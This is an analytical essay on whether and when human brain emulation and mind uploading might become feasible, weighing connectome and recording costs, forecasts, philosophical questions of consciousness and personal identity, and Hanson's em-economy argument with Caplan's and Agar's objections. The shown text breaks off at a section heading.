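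In one book on nanoethics, the editors argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a real one. Nordmann and Rip answer that this ignores the other work ethicists could have done with the same time and money. Their answer is good in principle, but they support it only with examples. They don't measure how much attention each topic received, or show that the people writing about mind-reading would otherwise have studied deep-brain stimulation.

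Some writers on AI make similar complaints. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that debates about whether future machines could have moral status draw concern away from the harm that existing algorithms do to people, especially disadvantaged groups. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), which is closer to Nordmann's original point, criticises "criti-hype", in which critics of a technology accept exaggerated claims about what it can do. For example, critics who warn about emotion-detection software may reinforce its makers' claim that it works.

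Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people remained concerned about AI's present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that quotes Hoes's figure of 10,800 participants, treats this as a refutation of the claim that existential risks distract from immediate harms. The finding is good evidence against that claim when it concerns public worry. It is much weaker evidence about research, because an ethicist has to divide limited time between the two problems, even if people can worry about both at once.

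### The replies

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, whether or not it is speculative. She argued that an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be severe enough, and that some of today's pressing issues may distract us from more important future ones. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, takes up her argument and adds that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now. But he accepts that ethicists have limited time and that human enhancement is probably not their most important subject. He concludes that they should give it less attention but not abandon it.

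Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who studies how societies assess new technologies, conceded more when he wrote in 2010, in a passage Rueda quotes, that much of the debate about enhancement was "pure speculation". He still thinks speculation has a place, as long as writers make clear how much anyone knows about the future they describe and don't present their work as applied ethics, which is supposed to guide actual decisions. He calls this explorative philosophy. For example, a philosopher could ask whether an upload would be the same person as the original, and learn something about personal identity even if nobody is ever uploaded.

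Nordmann allows nearly the same thing. He doesn't object to thought experiments, such as asking whether you would choose your own body and mind if you could have any, because nobody has to believe the scenario to learn from it. He, Grunwald and Martin Sand later edited *Hermeneutics, History, and Technology* (2023), which grew out of disagreements about speculative ethics and proposes studying visions of the future for what they reveal about the people who hold them. Such research might explain why uploading appeals to some people, but it wouldn't establish how likely uploading is.

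Nordmann's objection holds against writers who hide or skip P(X), but not against conditional reasoning itself. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* states its condition in the title. An economist can work out what wages would be in a world of uploads without expecting that world to exist. But it would be a mistake to plan a pension around those wages without asking how likely uploads are.

### When an unlikely condition deserves attention

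Whether to prepare for an uncertain technology is partly a question of expected value. Suppose that a harm can occur only if X happens and Y follows. The expected benefit of starting work on it now is

P(X) × P(Y|X) × L × r,

where L is the size of the harm and r is the share of it that we can prevent only by starting now. The work is worth doing if this is more than the same people could achieve elsewhere with the same money.

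In an example with invented numbers, a team of lawyers has funding for one year. They could draft rules to stop companies from running copies of people without their consent, or they could improve the safeguards for deep-brain stimulation, which would do £2 million worth of good. Let X be the event that uploading becomes feasible within 50 years, and let Y be widespread abuse of the copies. Suppose that P(Y|X) is 50% and that the abuse would do £100 billion of harm.

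| Situation | P(X) | Share of harm preventable only by starting now | Expected benefit of rules for uploads | Better use of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading is unlikely, but early rules help | 1% | 1% | £5 million | Rules for uploads |
| Uploading is much less likely | 0.1% | 1% | £0.5 million | Deep-brain stimulation |
| Uploading is unlikely, and most of the work can wait | 1% | 0.1% | £0.5 million | Deep-brain stimulation |

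If early rules prevent 1% of the harm, the lawyers should work on uploads as long as P(X) is above 0.4%. If P(X) is 1%, Roache's point holds, even though there is a 99% chance that nobody will need the rules within 50 years. If P(X) is 0.1%, Nordmann and Rip are right that the work takes too much time away from other problems. Someone who ignored P(X) would choose the rules in both cases, valuing them at £500 million, while anyone who dismissed uploading as science fiction would value them at nothing and never choose them.

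Timing can matter as much as probability. If engineers will have to emulate a mouse long before they can emulate a human, lawyers can do most of their work after the mouse emulation. Waiting is riskier with some other technologies. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (De Jong, 2025) gives the example of large quantum computers, which could undermine the protocols that now keep data secure. Designers can't remove this risk just by making the computers easy to adapt later, because the risk comes from what the computers can do.

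De Jong proposes matching the type of ethics to the maturity of the technology, using NASA's nine-level scale. At the lowest three levels, ethicists would mainly examine the hopes and concepts behind a technology, attending more to its likely effects as it matured. Human brain emulation would belong at these levels, since nobody has yet emulated even a mouse's brain. But de Jong says an unlikely scenario may still deserve serious attention if its impact could be vast, so the scale can't replace a judgement about expected value.

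That judgement is hard to make when, as de Jong puts it, the probabilities are "sheer unknowns". A funder who can't tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance can't use the table to choose between the two projects. The calculation still shows that the funder needs to find out whether P(X) is above or below 0.4%. The size of the harm and the benefit of starting early also need evidence, because a writer who can invent a large enough harm can make any possibility, however remote, seem worth preparing for.

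## The condition: whether and when a human brain could be emulated

Before putting a probability on human brain emulation, a forecaster has to decide what "feasible" means. It could mean at least four things: that emulation is possible in principle, that a laboratory could achieve it once at any cost, that large numbers of people could afford it, or that it could faithfully reproduce a particular person, as mind uploading requires.

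Progress towards one of these may not make another possible. For example, companies might run generic emulations cheaply without knowing how to copy any particular person.

Of the four meanings, possibility in principle is the least useful to a forecaster, because even if a computer could reproduce everything a brain does, researchers might never collect the data it would need. The other three depend on data and money, and researchers have measured some progress with both.

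Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three capabilities: recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its wiring and building a computer model of it. The map shows which neurons connect to which. The recordings show how those neurons behave, which modellers use to set the adjustable numbers in their equations, such as how quickly a neuron recovers after firing. Modellers also hold back some recordings to test whether the finished model predicts them.

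### Mapping the wiring

A complete wiring map, or connectome, comes from a dead brain. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two, so people have to check the results. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons writes that checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has more branches.

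The first connectome, of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 and cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron, a figure that Schons gives for fruit flies and Zanichelli and colleagues give for larval zebrafish. That is still far too much for a human brain:

| Brain | Neurons | Cost of a map at $100 per neuron | Price per neuron that would allow a $1 billion map |
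|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | about $7,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | about $14 |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | about $0.01 |

Mammals would really cost more than this, because checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

The price fell about 165-fold in the four decades after 1986. It would have to fall another 10,000-fold to reach one cent, which would take about 70 years at the same pace. Schons expects faster progress because of three recent advances. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces human checking about 80-fold. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to up to twenty times its normal size, so researchers can use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, labels neurons with combinations of proteins that give each one its own colour, making them easier to trace.

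Schons estimates that if software takes over nearly all the checking, a first mouse map would cost a few hundred million dollars and a first human map about $100 billion. The $100 billion is still about a hundred times what a human map would cost at the table's one-cent price. He gets the human figure by multiplying the mouse figure, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest piece researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. A US National Institutes of Health project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

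Fly maps are much further along. In June 2026 a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a map that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes it as the first complete map to do so. In September another team published a map of the 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map to date. Schons had expected a complete map of a larval zebrafish in 2026, but that September Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* still listed the zebrafish as a goal for the near future.

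### Recording activity

Recording is harder than mapping because the animal has to be alive. No one has recorded every neuron of any animal at once. The most anyone has recorded in the worm is about half of its roughly 300 neurons, and only for a few minutes. The worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

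Neurons are easier to record in larval zebrafish in some ways because the larvae are transparent. One team recorded more than 70,000 of a larva's roughly 100,000 neurons, but measured them only about once a second, while the fastest neurons change about a hundred times more quickly. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. In humans, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and in tiny areas.

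Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 measurements per neuron per second, or 17.2 trillion a second for a human brain. The best mouse recordings take about 20 million a second, so the gap is about 860,000-fold. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same research project, data collection grows roughly fivefold per decade. At that rate the gap would take about 85 years to close, and it may never close, because light doesn't travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they enter.

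Critics of emulation often argue that researchers have had the wiring of the worm C. elegans since 1986 and still can't emulate it, so they are unlikely to succeed with a brain nearly 300 million times larger. Schons replies that even the smallest animals can be hard to record, sometimes harder than much larger ones. This explains the failure with the worm well, but it gives little reason for optimism about human brains, which are even harder to record.

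So a human emulation will probably depend on inferring how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which researchers can study in dead tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative, and results from small animals are mixed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their direct connections.

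A model of the fruit fly brain is more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built it from the fly's wiring. They gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of contact points times a single constant. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that start feeding, much as it does in real flies. But Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains are very alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, while the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning. A method that reproduces a fly's feeding reflex may therefore fail to reproduce a person's memories.

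### Building a model that runs

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of real speed, so it took about ten hours. It was slow mainly because the GPUs had to wait for messages from one another.

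This was a test of computing power more than an attempt to copy anyone. The researchers had no human wiring map, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Schons describes the scan's resolution as a million times coarser than the width of a cell, far too coarse to capture the author's memories. The researchers also gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

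With better data, a large data centre could probably run a human emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate on the *State of Brain Emulation 2025* website that this would take one to three petabytes of memory and about ten billion billion operations a second. Schons equates this to roughly 20,000 GPUs, compared with 20 for a mouse, using the simplest kind of model neuron. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour, one emulated person would cost $40,000 an hour. That price would greatly limit who could afford an emulation, but it would not stop a rich government from doing it once.

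People can easily mistake lifelike behaviour in the smaller models for an emulation. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems had connected Shiu's fly model to a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, much sooner than Schons expects. Shiu works for Eon, owns shares in it and is one of Zanichelli's co-authors.

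Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, tested how much a video like this can prove. They connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn signals from the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, which shows that realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is right. The experiment doesn't show that Eon's model is wrong, because Eon used the fly's own wiring and says its fly doesn't rely on this kind of training.

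When The Decoder reported Eon's claim, the company had not released the part that joined the brain to the body. Mineault wrote six months later that nobody had uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to control a body in response to sensory input was still a research problem. A stricter test would compare activity inside the model with activity inside the animal, including when researchers switch particular neurons on or off. A condition such as "a team has emulated a mouse" should include a test like this, or someone may claim to have met it based on a good animation.

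### Why learning is harder to copy than wiring

An emulation needs the rules by which experience changes a brain, as well as the wiring that past experience has left. Without those rules, an emulated person might recall her childhood, but she would not remember this morning's conversation and could not learn a new job.

Wiring is easier to study than learning because researchers can take years to photograph a preserved brain. But a wiring map shows the connections at one moment, not how they change. To work out the rules of learning, researchers would have to watch the same connections before, during and after an animal learns something. They can't do this by mapping one animal twice, because making the first map destroys the brain.

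Recordings from living animals are still too short to fill the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the longest cover at most about a hundredth of an animal's life. One team recorded fruit flies on and off for a week, but followed only a small number of neurons. No substantial data show how connections in larval zebrafish change with experience. People also learn over years, so a rule that predicts a fly's behaviour over an afternoon could miss most of what matters in a human.

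Even models that leave out learning struggle to predict what a brain will do next. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

Forecasters could disagree about whether a model that can't learn is an emulation. In their full report, Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to model the growth and loss of connections between neurons. On the project's website, they leave learning out of the minimum standard and accept simpler model neurons. A forecast that used the website's definition could come true years before one that used the report's.

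### Schons's forecast

Based on this evidence, Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, if researchers succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's. The first human emulation would follow by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, so his estimates for human emulation range from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

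The forecast's dates apply only if someone first emulates a small brain, such as a fly's. Schons, writing in 2026, thinks a good emulation of one could arrive within three to eight years, but he doesn't give a probability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance of success by 2034, and a 30% chance of a human emulation by 2050 if that happens. Her probability for a human emulation by 2050 is then 21%, ignoring the small chance that someone succeeds with a human after failing with a fly. A newspaper that reported "human brain emulation by the late 2040s" would be leaving out the condition, which is the mistake Nordmann complained about.

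The dates also depend on money. Schons thinks the small brain would cost about $100 million, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions. According to the same summary, the world has spent only about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years. A $30 billion human project would equal 60 years of that spending. So Schons's date is partly a forecast of what governments and investors will fund, and researchers could miss it even if the science goes well.

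His cost estimates are somewhat inconsistent. He expects the first human wiring map to cost about $100 billion, but the first human emulation, which would need such a map or a substitute, to cost tens of billions. He may have based the cost of the map on current prices for microscopes and storage, which could fall a long way by the 2040s. His tenfold margin of error also covers the difference. Still, a funder would be wise to plan for the higher figure.

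The dates could be too early, because Schons relies on trends and on conversations with more than 50 researchers, and people who work on emulation are probably more hopeful about it than other neuroscientists. They could also be too late, because he expects only limited help from AI. He argues that the slowest steps involve handling living or preserved tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. This is persuasive for growing and preparing samples, but less so for tracing neurons, where software has already removed much of the work, or for choosing which experiments to run. If human-level AI arrives first, his dates could be far too late.

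Even if Schons's dates are right, they are for generic emulations, which he expects to come first because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough. To upload a particular person, they would need rules general enough to apply to anybody, and would then have to apply them to a map of that person's brain precisely enough to reproduce the person's own memories. Schons gives no date for this. An experiment with zebrafish is slight evidence of the difficulty. Immer and colleagues trained a model to predict one fish's brain activity, and found that training it first on two other fish didn't help. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that one failed attempt tells us little about whether data from several animals can be combined.

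### Would an upload be conscious?

If engineers eventually solve all these problems, they could scan a woman's brain and produce an emulation that remembers her wedding, makes her kind of joke and convinces her family. The emulation would pass any outward test, but a woman deciding whether to upload will want to know whether she would survive. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides this into two questions: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be her.

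Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. Others think consciousness is essentially biological. Massimo Pigliucci took the biological side in a reply to Chalmers in the same book. On this view, a simulated brain needn't feel anything, just as a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers answers that some properties carry over to a simulation, since a simulated computer is a computer. He thinks consciousness is more like computing than like wetness, because nobody has found a difference between neurons and silicon that would explain why only neurons could produce it.

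In his main argument, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain bit by bit. Each artificial part does exactly what the old neuron did, so the person behaves as before and says that nothing has changed. If the fully artificial brain isn't conscious, consciousness must have disappeared along the way. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would have turned a fully conscious person into an unconscious one. If it faded gradually, there would be people who had lost most of their experience, perhaps all sound or all colour, and sincerely believed that they had lost nothing. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

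The argument is strong against someone who accepts that the replacements are perfect and that people can't be so badly wrong about their own experience. A defender of the biological view can reject the second assumption. Chalmers stipulates that the person's behaviour stays the same, so the person would say they could still see colours whether or not they could, and their saying it gives us no new evidence. His case also weakens if the copy is only approximate, as any real emulation would be. An upload might pass every test its friends gave it and still differ from the original in whatever way matters for consciousness.

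### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a computer running an upload of him, DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, is still alive. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. If that is right, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn the copy into Dave. So it seems that Dave would not survive an upload that destroyed his brain.

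Someone who hopes to survive uploading has two main replies. The first is that Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to him, so DigiDave can be Dave only if BioDave is gone. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to another body, which seems odd. The second, which Chalmers prefers, is that Dave splits, like an imaginary patient whose brain halves live on in two different bodies. He survives in both, even though they are now two people.

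Chalmers also gives an argument on the other side. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any single operation kills him, so he seems to survive them all. The surgeons could do the same thing over hours or seconds, and it isn't obvious why replacing everything at once should be different. A sceptic can answer that the intermediate stages preserve the person, just as a ship remains the same ship when its planks are replaced one at a time, but not when a replica is built in another yard.

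Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive uploading. He would be happy to upload gradually, but he would hesitate to use a method that destroyed his brain. Researchers are now developing destructive methods, which slice up a dead brain. Nobody has a method for replacing living neurons one by one with working copies, so engineers are most likely to achieve destructive uploading first.

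Other philosophers are divided too. A 2009 survey of 931 of them included a question about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter. Of those who answered, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. The survey didn't cover uploading, where survival should seem more doubtful because the copy has no biological brain. More neuroscience is unlikely to settle the matter, because the two sides could agree about every physical fact and still disagree about whether the person survived.

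### Which kind of feasibility each outcome needs

Forecasters can still make predictions about uploading without settling these disputes, as long as they choose a condition that suits the outcome:

| Outcome | What has to be feasible |
|---|---|
| A laboratory runs one human emulation | A generic emulation, once, at any price |
| Emulations take over most human work | A generic emulation that can learn and is cheap to run |
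| Machines of any kind take over most human work | No kind of emulation |
| Large numbers of people upload, judged by memories and character | An emulation faithful to each customer, at a price that many people can pay |
| Those people survive | The same, and the uploads must also be conscious and be the same people |

The two kinds of mass adoption depend on different costs. One excellent scan might be enough for emulations to take over most work, since its owner could copy the software as often as she liked. Adoption would then depend on the cost of running each copy. That cost would have to fall a thousandfold, from the $40,000 an hour estimated above, before an emulation could compete with a worker who earns $40 an hour.

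Mass uploading also needs cheap scans, because each customer has a different brain. Schons expects that even after the first human wiring map, each further one would cost tens of billions of dollars at current equipment prices. At $10 billion each, mapping a million people would cost $10 quadrillion, most of a century's output for the world economy. His date of the late 2040s is for a single generic emulation. A forecast of mass uploading based on that date has to add the time it would take to make emulations personal and to bring the price of a scan down from billions of dollars to something closer to the price of a house.

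## The link: whether working uploads would bring about a transition

Uploading could work even if few people wanted it or no employer could afford it. *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) divides promises about new technologies into three claims: that the technology will work (feasibility), that people will adopt it and fit it into what they already do (usability), and that it will meet a need or solve a problem (desirability).

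One example from Lucivero and colleagues is a chip that would let men test their fertility at home. Engineers can check in a laboratory whether the chip counts sperm accurately. But its developers also assume that men will use it correctly and then wait for a gynaecologist to tell them the result. Lucivero and colleagues suggest asking patients and doctors whether that is plausible, and also asking who thinks the arrangement is good, since some patients may prefer to do without the gynaecologist.

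They warn that claims of feasibility are often too speculative, while claims of desirability are usually too conservative because people judge future technology by present-day morals. New technology can change those morals, as the contraceptive pill did. So if most people today say they would never upload, that is weak evidence of what people who grow up working alongside uploads would choose.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson argues that uploads could take over most work even if nearly everyone refused to become one. If he is right, cheap uploading is nearly sufficient for the broad transition, almost regardless of what most people want.

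### Hanson's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has yet built human-level AI by other means, so human labour is still valuable.
2. Uploads work, in the sense that they behave like the original people and can do useful jobs.
3. At least a few capable people are willing to upload and to have copies made of themselves.
4. Making and running a copy costs less than the copy can earn.
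5. Investors can lend money for copies, and nobody effectively stops the copying.
6. These few uploads go on making copies for as long as a copy could repay its loan and still have a life worth living.
7. So wages fall to about the lowest level that any one suitable upload will accept, and copies do most of the work.

Hanson based the first premise on his impression, after nine years in AI research, that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. If so, computers could match a brain's raw power long before anyone knew how to program them to think like one. Until someone did, people would still have to work, and most wealth would still consist of their ability to work, so a copy of a good worker would be worth a lot.

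Copying would also remove the usual limit on the supply of workers. Raising and training a lawyer takes about twenty years, but a copy of an uploaded lawyer could start work at once. The number of lawyers could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

The sixth premise doesn't require greed or a wish to have many copies. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether there should be more people like her. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she considers whether the copy would be glad to exist, as a parent might before having a child, and agrees if she thinks it would. Her copies then face the same choice and reason in the same way.

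Hanson uses "a few" uploads to mean enough that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. If only one contract lawyer had uploaded, she and her copies might agree to stop at a thousand and charge high fees. But if several lawyers had uploaded, each with her own group of copies, any group that limited its numbers would lose work to the others.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that human contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year and that there are 100,000 of them. An uploaded lawyer works out the lowest wage at which a copy of her would find life worth living:

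| Cost to the copy | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| Repaying a ten-year loan of $100,000 for her computer, at 5% interest | 13,000 |
| Electricity and repairs | 5,000 |
| The least she would accept for herself | 12,000 |
| **Lowest acceptable wage** | **30,000** |

The lawyer agrees to be copied because, at the going rate, a copy would earn $120,000 a year more than she needs. The copies compete for clients, which pushes a lawyer's earnings down to the $30,000 a copy needs. If clients still spend $15 billion a year on contracts, there is enough work for 500,000 lawyers. That is five times as many as before, but if no human lawyer will work for $30,000, all of them are copies.

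Now a second lawyer uploads. She would be content with $6,000 a year for herself, so her copies can work for $24,000, and the market has room for 625,000 of them. The first lawyer's copies lose their clients too, even though they were willing to work for much less than any human.

Hanson expects this to happen repeatedly. Investors would look for people who can do the job and will accept very little pay, since their copies are the most likely to repay a loan. Wages would therefore fall before long even if most people were unwilling to live on so little. They would stop falling when almost no capable upload thought another copy worth making, or when copies were so poor that spending any less on themselves would make them worse at their jobs. Hanson measures wages by the amount of work done because uploads could run at different speeds.

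He also gives several reasons why the fall might be slower or smaller. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so programmers would lose their jobs sooner than janitors. People learn most jobs by watching colleagues, and at first most of an upload's colleagues would be human. A team of near-identical copies might have few new ideas. A family of copies might also limit its numbers and charge more than a copy costs to run, as software companies do, to recover its training costs.

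The example depends heavily on the price of computing. It allows $18,000 a year for the computer and its upkeep, or $9 for each hour of a 2,000-hour working year. The previous section estimated a price of $40,000 an hour, which would have to fall more than 4,000-fold before Hanson's argument applied to this job.

### Why most people could refuse

Even a tiny minority of willing people would be enough to bring about a transition, because one upload can be copied to supply a million workers. Most technologies, by contrast, spread only if many people want them. If one person in ten million were willing, there would be about 800 worldwide, and Hanson suggests that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. These uploads wouldn't need the right skills beforehand, because a copy could borrow money to learn a new trade.

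The third premise is therefore quite easy to accept. The premises about cost, AI and law are much more doubtful, and the argument fails if any one of them is false. Nobody will pay for a copy if it costs more than a human worker, or if ordinary AI can already do the work for less, which is the subject of the next section. The few people willing to be copied can't multiply if courts won't enforce loans to copies, or if the police shut down the companies that make them.

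Hanson's argument gives much weaker support for the narrow transition, since all the copies could come from a few dozen people. It even gives a reason to expect that few others would be uploaded. Early uploads would have more experience and a proven record, so a lender would usually do better to pay for another copy of an early upload than to pay for scanning someone new. This advantage is largest when scanning costs far more than copying, as Schons's estimates suggest it will at first.

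People might still pay to be uploaded in order to live longer. Hanson thinks that someone who uploaded and refused to be copied could become "effectively immortal". But the broad transition could make the narrow one harder, because falling wages would leave anyone without savings or investments less able to pay.

### What *The Age of Em* added

Hanson developed the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which "em" is his abbreviation for a brain emulation. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* summarises it at length. The core argument is the same, but Hanson now gives a rough date, about a century away, and describes how a society of ems would work, including details such as its cooling pipes and swear words.

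Much of the new detail concerns copies that exist only briefly. A hospital could save an uploaded surgeon after a good night's sleep and start a fresh copy of her each morning. The copy would perform surgery until it grew tired, and then the hospital would delete it. Hanson expects some ems not to mind this, because other copies of them would carry on, and he expects employers to choose the ems who don't mind. In the essay he had already compared this kind of deletion to forgetting what happened at a party.

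In the book, Hanson also assumes that an em economy would double every month, whereas the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Ems would soon number in the trillions. Their society would last perhaps one or two calendar years before something else replaced it, but many ems would think so much faster than humans that they would live through thousands of years of history in that time. Ordinary humans would be unable to earn a living, but those who had invested would become extremely rich.

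In 1994 Hanson said only that the scenario seemed "rather likely". In the book, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming them.

Hanson's 30% and 10% are estimates of how often his analysis will be useful, not of the chance that ems would transform the economy or the chance that they will. Nor can we divide 10% by 30% to get a one-in-three chance that his assumptions hold, because both figures are minimums and the analysis might be useful in some futures where the assumptions fail. The book's figures therefore don't provide a value for P(X), P(Y|X) or P(Y), although they show that Hanson was far from certain.

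### Caplan's objections

In an Econlib review of Hanson's book, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted for the sake of argument that emulation would work but objected to what Hanson inferred from it. Hanson often reasons that ems will do something because humans do it, yet he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. In a later Econlib post (2016), he concluded that at least 90% of the book's details were wrong.

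This is a good objection to Hanson's account of em culture, but it doesn't undermine the argument about wages. Docile workaholics would accept lower pay than most people would, so wages would fall at least as far.

Caplan's point matters more for who makes the decisions. He argues that if ems were obedient, humans would own nearly everything and stay in charge, and the ems would dominate them no more than employees dominate shareholders. On that view, machines would take over the work but not the decisions, which is only half of the broad transition. When a reader suggested that humans would control the ems, Hanson replied that control isn't always easy and that shareholders have little control over large companies. His reply seems stronger for ems than for ordinary employees, since an owner can't supervise a workforce that does years of work in a day.

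Caplan also considers what would happen if ems were as human as Hanson believes. They might then take everything that humans own. Hanson thinks they would be reluctant to, because ems would depend on the same courts and banks as humans and would not want to put their own property at risk. Caplan answers that ems would have so many generations in one human year that even a small risk would add up. If there were 100 generations, each with a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within the year would be

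1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or about 40%, the figure he gives. The arithmetic is right, but he doesn't give any evidence for the 0.5%. If the chance were 0.01% per generation, the yearly risk would be only 1%.

Caplan is most scornful of Hanson's claim that the economy would double every month. Hanson bases it partly on a 3D printer that can print about half its own parts in three days, and partly on the assumption that the next speed-up in growth will be as large as those brought by farming and industry. Caplan replies that planning rules, scarce materials and any essential task that ems did badly would hold growth back. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

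The broad transition doesn't need monthly doubling, though his doubts about it are reasonable. If the growth rate doubled, the economy would double every seven or eight years and be about 16 times as large after thirty years. Copies would replace workers at any rate of growth, provided the copies were cheaper. Slower growth would delay the transition because fewer new computers would be built each year.

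### Whether uploading would be prudent

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that sensible people would refuse to upload even if they were fairly confident of surviving. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to replace their brains with electronics bit by bit until they have left biology behind. Agar models his argument on Pascal's wager, in which a person who doubts that God exists should try to believe anyway, because the possible reward is infinite. He names his own version after John Searle, who holds that a computer can manipulate symbols but can't understand anything:

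| | Computers can be conscious | Computers can't be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep your brain** | You live, with the improvements a brain allows | You live, with the improvements a brain allows |
| **You upload and destroy your brain** | You live, with far greater improvements | You die, and an unconscious machine replaces you |

This wager, unlike Pascal's, has no infinite reward, so the probabilities matter. Agar thinks that someone who is 80% sure that computers can be conscious should still refuse to upload, because a 20% chance of death is too high.

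Whether he is right depends on how much better life as an upload would be. Let p be the chance of surviving, V the value of life as an upload and B the value of the life you would otherwise have, and count death as zero. Someone who wants to maximise expected value should upload if

p × V > B.

If p is 0.8, V has to be more than 1.25 times B. An enthusiast who expects to become millions of times more intelligent will think V easily meets this condition.

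Agar gives two replies. One is that value doesn't rise in proportion to ability. Most of us would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the first million buys most of what we want. Similarly, he expects medicine to give people very long, healthy lives before anyone can upload, and those lives would already satisfy most of their desires. The other reply is that a vastly more intelligent being might stop caring about what its original cared about, including her children. For a healthy person with centuries ahead of her, V might then be only slightly greater than B, or even less.

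For a dying person whose alternative is a few months in hospital, uploading could be worthwhile even with a small chance of survival. Agar accepts this exception but expects it to be rare, because he thinks medicine will overcome the major diseases before uploading becomes available. If uploading comes first, a large share of the population will eventually have little to lose by trying it.

None of this weakens Hanson's argument about wages much, because the argument requires only a few volunteers. Hanson suggests that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, whose bodies are frozen after death in the hope of later revival. They have no remaining life to risk. Agar concedes that some people will upload even if it is irrational. An unconscious upload could also do a lawyer's work just as well as a conscious one.

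Agar's argument is a serious obstacle to the narrow transition, where millions of people would have to choose to upload. Early uploads couldn't settle other people's doubts just by saying they were conscious. But people don't always wait for proof. Someone whose sister had uploaded ten years ago and still phoned every Sunday might stop worrying about whether uploads are conscious.

### The technological completion conjecture

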